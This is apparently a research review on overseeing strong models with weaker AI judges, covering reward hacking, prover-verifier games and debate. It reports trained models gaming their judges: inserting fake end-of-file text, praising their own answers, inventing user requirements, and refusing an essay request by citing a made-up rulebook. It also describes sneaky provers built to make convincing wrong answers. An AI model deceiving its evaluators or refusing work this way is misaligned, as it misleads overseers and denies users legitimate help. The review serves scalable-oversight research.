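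#### Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide

Before training the chat models, the researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on ordinary answers. A score of 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference score during long training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
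| The same, with a scoring guide for each request | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4 billion parameters, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion parameters, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion parameters, reasons but never saw the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |

The 14-billion-parameter judge with a scoring guide agreed most closely with the reference judge, yet training against it led to reward hacking. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed less closely, but training against it produced models that the reference judge rated highly. So a judge's accuracy on unoptimised answers doesn't show how well it will work throughout a training run.

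Liu and colleagues conclude that a small judge needs access to the reasoning of the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, to train models that the reference judge rates highly. That is probably right, but the models' outputs suggest a less welcome reason for it. A small judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also acquire its weaknesses, in which case any trick that works on the small judge will work on the large one. Judges that hadn't copied its reasoning had different weaknesses, and the reference judge could detect the tricks that exploited them.

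The amount of reasoning also mattered. When the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 43 tokens (pieces of words) before scoring instead of about 980, it agreed with the reference judge less, and models trained against it hacked more severely. But the longer reasoning took a lot of compute. The researchers used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the chat models, so judging did not take much less compute than generating in this case.

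### Better writing or better deception?

The Llama model also did very well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that its training had not targeted. GPT-4.1 compares the model's answer to each request with a fixed baseline's answer, and the score reflects how often the model wins. Liu and colleagues also tried training with a judge that chose between two answers instead of scoring one at a time, but this took about six times as long. The table compares both Llama models with some well-known models from 2025.

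| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that compares answers | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched o3, and in creative writing both versions beat GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The models got these scores by deceiving the judge. The model trained on comparisons had learned to add text that looked like the end of a file, to praise its own answer repeatedly, and to add to the request extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own and marked the other answer down for ignoring them.

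The Llama model found a strategy that worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, even though it was weaker than both and had not trained directly against either. This is strong evidence against relying on a fixed judge's verdict alone. In Lee's arrangement, the judge would be weaker than the model, which should make the problem worse.

The result also weakens Lindner's expectation that an overseer will mark down steps that look weird for the task. A person would find it very weird for a model to refuse to write an essay about good habits and then quote an invented rulebook. The judges gave this answer top marks because it included an explanation for the weirdness. The model had in effect learned to submit an argument along with its answer, as Lee's scheme encourages.

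A single study is limited evidence. Models that started from two Qwen versions did not do as well on Arena-Hard as the Llama model, which the researchers attribute to differences between the starting models. The requests were also all open-ended, whereas self-praise would not change a Lean checker's verdict on a proof. And the deception was obvious from a few answers, so a developer who regularly read samples would have caught it, though the next strategy that training found might have been harder to spot.

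Another result suggests that training against some judges produces little gain in the first place. When the researchers used the ordinary Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without training it on the reference judge's scores, the chat models quickly earned higher scores from it but showed only limited improvement in the reference judge's scores. This is the study's closest case to asking a general-purpose model whether it is convinced, and here the commenter's doubt about capability seems largely justified.

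### Judges go out of date even when nobody tries to fool them

A fixed judge could also become less accurate simply because the answers it reads no longer resemble those it learned from. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect without any attempt at persuasion in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*. They collected answers to competition-style mathematics problems from an older, weaker group of models, which got about 25% right on a single attempt, and a newer, stronger group, which got about 45% right.

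They then trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge read one right and one wrong answer from the same model and had to choose the right one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the answers in both orders, so a judge that guessed independently each time would get credit for 25% of the pairs.

Every judge trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, with all three training methods. Retraining on the stronger models' answers improved accuracy in every case. The gain was small when judges only imitated good judgments, but it reached 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge when training also included bad judgments to avoid.

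Unfamiliarity seems to explain much of the loss when judges move from weaker models' answers to stronger models' answers. Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' wrong answers are harder to spot, but if that were the whole explanation, judges trained on the stronger models' answers should have found the weaker models' answers easier. Instead, they did worse on them in all but one case. The loss was still larger when judges moved from weak answers to strong ones than the other way round.

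Training changes the strong model's answers, so a fixed judge may lose accuracy both because the answers become unfamiliar and because their mistakes get harder to spot. The size of the loss from unfamiliarity is uncertain, because Singh and colleagues compared models from different families. One model's answers may change less over a training run than answers differ between families, or more if the run is long.

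Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. The judge may therefore be least reliable on the unfamiliar problems where a developer most wants the strong model to improve.

The researchers restored much of the lost accuracy by giving judges trained on the weaker models' answers one further pass through the stronger models' answers. Two of the three then judged strong answers about as well as judges trained on those answers from the beginning. But this extra training relied on problems with known solutions to show the judge which answer was right. A developer would have no such solutions for an open-ended research proposal, where the judge's verdict may be the only score available.

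## Would training the judge as well solve the problem?

A judge that keeps learning could adapt to the strong model's new answers and lose the weaknesses that training exploits. What it learns depends on what the developer rewards. The developer could reward the judge when the task goes well, as Lee originally proposed, or show it right and wrong answers and reward it for telling them apart. The objection that the commenter called "pretty fatal" applies to a judge rewarded when the task goes well.

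### Rewarding the judge when the task goes well

Suppose the strong model proposes a change to the company's program. The judge either installs it or writes its own repair, and a month later the judge is rewarded based on the outcome. The strong model is still rewarded when the judge accepts its change.

In the earlier example, the judge scored a plain repair at 0.8 and a change with a hidden helper function at 0.6, although the repair would earn 5 points of outcome reward and the change with the helper function 9. If the judge occasionally accepts a change with a helper function, it gets 9 points, and training raises the score it gives such changes. Once that score passes 0.8, the strong model gets the most reward by proposing helper functions, so it learns to propose them.

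The strong model gets no direct credit for what happens later in the month, but those results still affect its training through the judge, whose preferences now reflect them. MONA's rule against scoring an action by its result wouldn't prevent this, because the judge scores each change before anyone runs it, using what it learned from the results of earlier changes.

The participant who compared Lee's scheme with MONA said this leads to a strong model that suggests exactly the actions that maximise reward and a weak model that carries out whatever the strong model suggests. Lee agreed that this would happen in the limit of an infinitely powerful judge that cared only about reward.

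#### Can a judge go on accepting everything?

Lee responded to the rubber-stamp argument by saying that if the judge rewards all advice equally, the strong model has no reason to give good advice and will start to offer impressive nonsense. The judge then loses points by accepting it and has to learn to tell good advice from bad.

The signal disappears when the judge accepts a whole group of proposals, because every advantage is then zero. But a zero advantage leaves the strong model unchanged, so it doesn't lead to nonsense by itself. The strong model drifts into nonsense only if the judge still scores some proposals above others for reasons that have little to do with their worth. This is quite likely, because a judge that installs everything earns the same outcome reward whatever scores it gives. The participant had noticed this gap too, and just assumed that the judge would give high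 scores to the advice it decided to follow.

Whether the judge then learns to discriminate depends on how often the advice is bad. Suppose a share *g* of the proposals are worth 9 points and the rest are worth nothing, while the judge's own repair is worth 5. Each bad proposal it refuses gains 5 points, and each good one it refuses costs 4. If the judge accepts a share *t* of the good proposals and *f* of the bad ones, then compared with accepting everything,

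gain from selecting = 5(1 − g)(1 − f) − 4g(1 − t)

For a judge with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, selecting is worthwhile until about 92% of the proposals are good. For a poor judge with *t* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4, it stops being worthwhile at about 65%.

So both processes can occur in one training run. When many proposals are bad, the judge gains by telling good ones from bad ones, which gives the strong model a useful signal. As the proposals improve, the judge becomes more lenient and the signal weakens. If the proposals then get worse, the judge again gains by discriminating. The system might settle near the threshold or oscillate around it.

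Lee's answer is therefore a reasonable defence of the scheme's capability, but not of its constraint on the strong model. The calculation counts any proposal that earns 9 points as good, including the helper function. The judge learns to refuse worthless changes but accept hacks that earn points, so it can stop constraining the strong model even if it never accepts everything.

#### A lightly trained judge

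Lee was more hopeful about a judge that gets some training on results, but much less than the strong model. Lee thought such a system could match an ordinary reinforcement learning model, such as OpenAI's o3, and still be safer. A more "human-like" judge would favour ideas that people recognise as brilliant once they see them over ideas that work for no reason anyone can understand.

The participant expected a lightly trained judge to act partly on long-term reward and partly on its original values, with no guarantee about the balance between them. They thought it seemed safer than a heavily trained judge, but "not a lot safer".

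A simple model supports that caution. Suppose training moves the judge's scores part of the way from its original opinion to the actual outcome, on a scale where 9 points count as 1 and 5 points as 0.56. If *w* is the weight on the outcome, the scores are

plain repair: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.56w
helper function: 0.6(1 − w) + w

The helper function starts to score higher than the plain repair when *w* reaches about 0.31. The strong model learns to propose whatever scores highest, so even a small difference in score can eventually change its behaviour completely. A judge that still relies mostly on its original opinion could therefore train the strong model to cheat.

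The honest but unusual reorganisation from the same example also started at 0.6 and earns 9 points, so it overtakes the plain repair at the same moment. The judge has no result that distinguishes the reorganisation from the helper function, so in this example light training cannot add the extra capability without also adding the extra risk.

Lee also suggested using other alignment techniques to keep the judge's behaviour human-like. The participant asked why a developer wouldn't apply them to the strong model directly. Lee replied that applying them to both models might reduce capability too much, while applying them only to the judge would still let the strong model find clever ideas. That helps only if the judge understands the ideas it approves. Lee eventually described the trained judge as a sort of backup in case MONA isn't capable enough.

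### Letting the weaker model finish the task

A developer can also use results without training the weaker model at all. In a design called *incremental steering*, the strong model takes one step, a fixed weaker model carries on from there, and the final result determines the strong model's reward:

reward for a step = average final result when the weaker model continues from it

A participant in the discussion with Lee had thought of the design before getting involved with MONA, as a way to make a model's written reasoning reflect its real reasons. A step is rewarded only if the weaker model can use it. The weaker model doesn't rate the step, so flattery brings no reward.

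In the earlier two-step task, the reorganisation was worth 2 points if the judge followed it with the obvious edits and 10 if the judge followed it with better ones. Under incremental steering, the weaker model would make the obvious edits, so the reorganisation would earn 2 points, less than the plain repair's 5. To earn 10, the strong model would have to explain the better edits clearly enough for the weaker model to make them. A helper function that only the strong model knows how to use would earn it no extra reward.

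One of the two drawbacks the participant named is that training needs more samples. The weaker model has to finish the task many times to show how good a step is, while a judge can score the step after reading it once. If one step leads to success 50% of the time and another 60%, it takes roughly 200 attempts from each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

The strong model might also manipulate the weaker one into a multi-step reward hack. Lee thought the weaker model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably. Otherwise the strong model would learn to spend part of its reasoning steering towards them, and would keep pursuing them when it worked alone.

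In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the trained agent learned to steer a frozen decision-maker through the tone of its summaries, which suggests that this danger is real.

In a similar proposal on LessWrong, the weaker model drafts a solution, reads the strong model's comments and tries again. The strong model is rewarded for the improvement. To discourage it from just giving away the answer, a third, even weaker model also tries the problem with the comments. If that model succeeds, the comments probably gave away too much. According to the proposal, the strong model could still nudge the weaker one towards a hack, but people would probably notice. The loan agent's nudges, though, would have been hard to notice in any single summary.

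### Rewarding the judge for telling right from wrong

A judge rewarded for matching ground-truth labels gains nothing by accepting a hack, provided the labels mark the hack as wrong. If a company labels a code change "right" whenever its tests pass, a change that switches off a failing test also gets that label, and the judge learns to accept it, just as it would under outcome reward. Labelled training therefore protects against hacks only where the labels are harder to game than the outcome measure. Most experiments use mathematics problems with known answers, where such labels are easy to get.

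Training the judge on labels can still fail when most solutions are wrong. *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a verifier together, found that the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect, which was usually right because the generator made mostly wrong solutions early in training. The researchers fixed this by weighting right and wrong solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 10 of 100 solutions are right, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

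Later in training, nearly every solution may be right, and a judge can then do well by accepting everything. Reweighting can make the few wrong solutions count for more, but it can't give the judge new kinds of mistakes to learn from.

### Prover-verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, kept generating convincing mistakes by training the strong model to make them. The strong model, called the *prover*, and the weaker one, called the *verifier*, both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. They worked on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

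The prover played one of two roles, set by its prompt. It earned reward for solutions that were right and convincing in the helpful role, and for solutions that were wrong and convincing in the sneaky role.

In each round of training, the verifier first learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using an equal number of each. The researchers then froze it and trained the prover by reinforcement learning. In the main run, they stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. They added those solutions to the next verifier's training data so that the same trick would be less likely to work again. Both models restarted from their original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changed between rounds.

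Each round therefore trains a strong model against a fixed weaker judge, as in the fixed-judge version of Lee's proposal, except that correctness also affects the strong model's reward.

#### How the reward combines correctness and persuasion

The researchers compared two formulas. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ that score minus the average for all the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. An answer fits the role if it is right for the helpful prover or wrong for the sneaky one. The Signed Relative Convincingness reward is

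−1, if V′ is zero or less
V′, if V′ is positive and the answer fits the role
−V′, if V′ is positive and the answer doesn't fit the role

The Correctness-Gated Convincingness reward is

V, if the answer fits the role
−2, if it doesn't

Here are both rewards for four invented solutions by the helpful prover, with an average score of 1.

| Solution | V | V′ | Signed reward | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
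| Right, very convincing | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −2 |

The signed reward worked better than the gated reward, even though it ranks a fairly convincing wrong answer above an unconvincing right one. With the gated reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to fool the verifier in later rounds.

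Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the gated reward let the two provers develop different styles, so the verifier could tell which prover had written a solution without checking the mathematics. They trained a very small model to guess which prover wrote each solution. With the signed reward, it guessed almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than chance in the last. With the gated reward, the two provers stayed easy to tell apart. So even with correct labels, a judge can learn to rely on a feature that accompanies correctness and is easier to detect.

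#### Did the verifier become harder to fool?

Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack the verifiers. The attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When verifiers were a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by pre-training computation, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against those from rounds after the initial one. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

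Verifiers only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size made training unstable and produced weak provers. Verifiers as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, this is some support for using a weaker judge, as long as it can still check the work.

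Another of their experiments comes closer to Lee's rule. The prover had no assigned role and its only reward was the verifier's score, so it could gain by being convincing whether or not it was right. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its answers were right, then added right and wrong solutions from throughout that round to the next verifier's training data. With larger verifiers, the prover's accuracy peaked higher before falling, and over the rounds it generally took longer to start falling.

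This is direct evidence that training a strong model only to convince a fixed weaker judge can ruin the strong model's accuracy, even when the judge was trained on labelled answers. But it suggests that retraining the judge can delay the damage, even if the strong model still isn't rewarded for correctness. The developer still needs known answers to retrain the judge and to detect the drop in accuracy.

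#### What people could check

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors also judged solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds per solution, and made about 16,000 judgments. When training rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became longer, solved each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions.

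The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds. By the end, they were about as easy to judge as those of the starting model, which had learned from mathematics written by people. They were also right more often. Nobody had trained the prover on human ratings, so what helped the small verifier also seems to have helped people.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People found them harder to judge in later rounds of a pilot with ten contractors, but the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline in accuracy and practice could have hidden some of it. The same pilot found no significant change in people's accuracy on solutions from the prover whose only reward was the verifier's score.

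The game improved legibility, but according to OpenAI it achieved half the performance gain of training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. Part of it may come from using one set of weights for both roles, since the helpful prover's accuracy fell near the end of each round. The signed reward probably adds to it by penalising correct answers that don't convince the verifier. The prover also had to find the answer and convince the verifier in the same text, and Kirchner and colleagues suggested that using separate models for these two jobs might reduce or remove the tax.

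### Finding the answer first and explaining it afterwards

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested that idea. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then froze it. A second model, the *translator*, had to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator received the true answer and argued for a different one. The verifier learned from both translators' solutions, as in the earlier game.

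The solver and translators started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and the verifier from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, both old and small by 2026 standards. The table gives their accuracy on 1,024 test problems from GSM8K-Aug, an expanded set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
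| Prover trained with the older game | 22.3% |

The translator lowers accuracy by only about one problem in the whole test, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator followed 99.8% of the time. The result shows that a developer can add an explanation without changing the answer, but it is little evidence of whether the explanation is any good.

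Kim and Lee did not test the explanations on people. They observed that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and published an example from the last round. The task is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator gives 42 for yesterday, calculates 126 for today and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but answers 126.

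A verifier has to do the missing addition itself to tell the right solution from the wrong one. That is easy for this sum, but in a harder problem the verifier might not be able to do the missing step. The example shows that a solution can get shorter and satisfy a trained verifier without becoming easier to check, though one example can't show how often this happens.

The 22.3% for the older method probably exaggerates the legibility tax. Kim and Lee changed the method in several ways, including giving the sneaky prover the correct answer, and stopped at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. Their solver could also reason before the translator wrote the final version, while the older method's prover had to write its solution directly. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the gap. They put the difference in the original experiment at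 about 20 points, with 60% accuracy for the game and 80% for correctness alone.

Separating the two jobs fits mathematics well because a sound proof is enough, however the solver found the answer. It fits Knight Lee's purpose less well, because he wanted the strong model to gain nothing from reasons the judge can't follow, and outcome reward lets the solver gain from them. A solver could choose the helper function for its hidden effect, and a translator could then write an innocent explanation for it. The verifier might still reject the change, but nothing in the solver's own training would discourage it from proposing it.

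Both versions of the game also need ground truth to teach the solver the answers, provide the verifier's labels, and define a wrong answer for the sneaky role.

### Training both models at the same time

In prover-verifier games, the judge stays fixed within each round. Several groups have instead updated both the generator and the verifier throughout training. *RL Tango* does this with two separate models of about 7 billion parameters each, and the verifier starts out weaker at mathematics than the generator.

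The verifier reads a solution and marks each step right or wrong before giving an overall verdict. It earns a reward only when the verdict matches the known answer. The generator earns a reward for the right answer and a smaller reward for each step the verifier marks correct. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks to 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on right answers alone.

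The verifier improved too. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find errors in individual steps, it scored 43.9, close to the 45.5 scored by a mathematics model about ten times its size. A judge that starts with little skill can evidently learn a lot from labels.

The researchers tested a fixed verifier on a simpler task, in which models with 1.5 billion parameters had to join the last letters of several words. The generator made no progress for the first 20 steps. It improved only as the training schedule gave the verifier's scores less weight, and it finished below a generator trained with no verifier. An inaccurate fixed judge was therefore worse than no judge in this task, even though the generator was also learning from the right answers.

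These results are limited evidence about training a generator only to convince a judge, because the generator's reward always depended partly on the known answers. In the main experiments, the researchers also reduced the weight on the verifier's marks from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, partly to limit reward hacking. They did not rely on the verifier late in a run, even though they were still training it.

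Other work uses a single model in both roles. *V₁* (2026) compared a model that learned to verify its own latest solutions with one that learned to verify solutions written before training began. The first did better on every benchmark, which fits the earlier finding that judges lose accuracy on answers unlike those they learned from.

#### Doing without known answers

In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a model as both solver and verifier without an answer key. The model solves each problem many times, and its most common answer serves as a provisional label. If nearly all attempts agree, the label is probably right, so the researchers use it to train the verifier. If few attempts agree, the verifier chooses among the leading answers, or skips the problem if it rejects them all. When agreement is moderate, the researchers use the most common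 answer without checking it, because the verifier's choice was no more accurate in those cases.

These are the average results on six benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Most common answer as the label | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| The same, with a trained verifier and rewards for variety | 42.5% | 70.0% |
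| Known answers | 45.6% | 70.2% |

The method also rewards varied solutions, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the verifier. But when Li and colleagues froze the verifier, its accuracy fell as the generator changed, and it began to hinder training. *CoVerRL* (2026) also takes its labels from the most common answer, and trains the verifier to filter out errors that the model makes consistently. *Sci-CoE* (2026) extends joint training to scientific reasoning, updating the solver and the verifier in the same batch.

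Because these methods take their labels from the model itself, the verifier may learn to approve a mistake that most of the model's attempts share. A verifier with the same weights as the generator also can't be the separate, weaker model that people have reason to trust. Taking the most common answer as correct works when the answer is a number, but not when it is a research proposal or a 2,000-line program, because no two attempts will be the same.

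Even a separate judge may not stay weak if a developer keeps training it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking solutions made it about as good at solving problems as ordinary training did. Training the judge for long enough might therefore produce a second strong model, which the developer would need new reasons to trust.

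Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility will carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them. They think training on many kinds of problems could help, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

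## Can a fixed judge be helped instead of trained?

A developer can change what the judge reads without changing its weights. The judge could question the strong model about its proposal, or a second strong model could point out mistakes in that proposal. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied what a weak checker can learn from a powerful party it doesn't trust, and their results give a standard for evaluating such help.

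### What a weak checker can be sure of

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful *prover* tries to convince a limited *verifier* that a claim is true. Two probabilities describe how well the procedure works:

completeness, c: if the claim is true, some prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least c
soundness error, s: if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept with probability above s

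A good procedure has c close to 1 and s close to 0. c and s resemble *t* and *f*, the shares of right and wrong answers that a judge accepts, but *t* and *f* are averages over the answers the judge sees, while s covers every argument anyone could make, including those that only a long training run would find. In the earlier example, *f* rose from 10% to 60% although the judge's weights never changed. If the judge had a soundness error of 10%, *f* could not have risen above 10%, whatever arguments the model learned to make.

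Some claims can be proved with a short certificate. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, and a mathematician can supply a proof in Lean. Problems whose certificates a computer can check quickly form the class NP. Other claims have no known short certificate. To show that White can force a win in a long board game, the prover might have to list a reply to every move Black could make.

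A verifier that can ask random questions can check many more claims. According to a 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, it can check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This includes claims about which player can force a win in many games of limited length.

The proof of the theorem uses a method called sum-check. In a small example, x and y can each be 0 or 1, and the prover claims that the four values of

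g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2y

add up to 9. This is true, because the values are 0, 2, 1 and 6. The verifier can check the total without adding them up:

1. The prover sends a formula for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1), with x left open. The right formula is 5x + 2.
2. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 7, and confirms that they add up to 9.
3. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 7. The formula gives 37, so the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 37.
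4. The prover sends a formula for g(7, y), which is 23y + 7. The verifier confirms that y = 0 and y = 1 give 7 and 30, which add up to 37.
5. The verifier picks a random y, say 10, and calculates g(7, 10) from the original formula. Both formulas give 237, so it accepts.

If the prover instead claims a total of 10, it has to send a wrong formula, such as 6x + 2, to pass step 2. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random x will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to prove. At x = 7, it would have to show that the sum is 44 when it is really 37. The prover gets through both random checks with a false total at most about 2% of the time.

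The verifier could add four numbers without help, but with 50 variables there would be about a thousand trillion values to add, and the method would take only 50 rounds. The verifier needs only arithmetic, and the prover gains nothing by sounding persuasive.

### Why this does not carry over to a model reading prose

Step 3 sets x to 7, although x could only be 0 or 1 in the original problem. This works for a formula, but not for a judgement such as whether a contract clause is acceptable. A person can't say what the verdict would be if some yes-or-no feature of the clause had the value 7.

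*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. IP = PSPACE doesn't extend to computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, and the paper cites a proof that no efficient method with a single prover can cover all such computations. Intuitively, if a result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, the verifier has to check them all.

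They show a single prover can still be enough in two cases. In the first, the oracle is a simple kind of formula, so setting x to 7 makes sense again. In the second, the computation is *robust*, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's answers is wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers, and in the most efficient version the sample size is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

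Whether a program has a hidden security hole is not a robust question, because the answer depends on every line. Checking 60 random lines of a 2,000-line program would find at least one fault about 95% of the time if 5% of the lines were faulty, but only 3% of the time if a single line were faulty.

Chen and colleagues' guarantees stop a prover from misreporting the oracle's answers, but they assume those answers are correct. This is a problem when the judge is a language model that reads a proposal. In Lee's arrangement, the judge is both the verifier and the source of the judgements, and the strong model writes the text that influences them. Nobody has proved a useful soundness bound for a language model in this position. Such a bound may not exist for some judges, since Liu and colleagues' trained model earned top marks by refusing requests and inventing a policy that banned them.

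### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second strong model to help the judge. Two agents take turns making short statements, a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information, and both train by playing this zero-sum game against each other.

Suppose any security hole in a 2,000-line change would lie in a single line, and the strong coding model claims there is no hole. The opponent says which half of the change contains one, then which half of that half, and so on. After 11 rounds, one line is left for the judge to examine. The judge only needs to recognise a hole that the opponent has found. An opponent would also help in the two-step task, where the strong model could win approval for a reorganisation by describing worthless follow-up edits.

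In theory, debate lets a fast judge settle any claim in PSPACE, the same class that random questioning covers, and this result still holds when the computation consults an oracle. Chen and colleagues point out that the result assumes both models have equal ability and the right incentives, and that one of them is truthful. The last condition depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true of a given task.

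In the original theory, both debaters also have unlimited computing power. Real models don't, so a liar might win by making an argument that would take too long to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces debates in which the honest side can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has no limit.

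#### Flaws that neither side can find

Another difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*. A debater breaks a false claim into parts, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can work out which. In a standard example, a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime, and divides the claim into "it has no factor below a billion", "it has no factor between one and two billion", and so on. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the honest debater knows that the claim is false but can't say which part is wrong.

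Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by making the opponent an estimator, which gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which part to examine next, and does well if the estimator's probability for it is badly wrong.

Suppose there are 100 parts, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can call the whole claim false while giving each part a 99% chance of being true. The prover would benefit from picking the false part, where 99% is far off, but it can't identify that part either, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw from everybody.

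The guarantee holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. The security example fails this condition. If the probability that each of 2,000 lines is safe drops from 100% to 99.95%, and the risks are independent, the probability that the whole program is safe drops from 100% to about 37%.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator to play this game on reading-comprehension questions. They report that the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They may be right, but both players were copies of a model with only 1 billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed even to give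 a valid probability. The result is therefore little evidence of how capable models would play.

### Showing arguments to a judge, without training

Most experiments on debate compare it with *consultancy*, in which one strong model argues for an answer and a weaker judge decides whether to believe it. Of the widely tested setups, consultancy is the closest to Lee's, though most of these experiments don't train the consultant on the judge's verdicts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In his version, the consultant must argue for the wrong answer 50% of the time. In *open consultancy*, it argues for the answer it chooses.

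Early results were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters read a story that the judge could not see, and debate beat consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. Part of the benefit in the first study probably came from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, which wouldn't help a judge that has all the evidence but can't follow it.

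Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges of that second kind. A strong model answered a coding or logic problem, a copy of it acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the answer was right. They added mathematics problems in an updated post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*

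The table gives the judge's macro-F1 score in three conditions. Macro-F1 averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts every answer gets a low score. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
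| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

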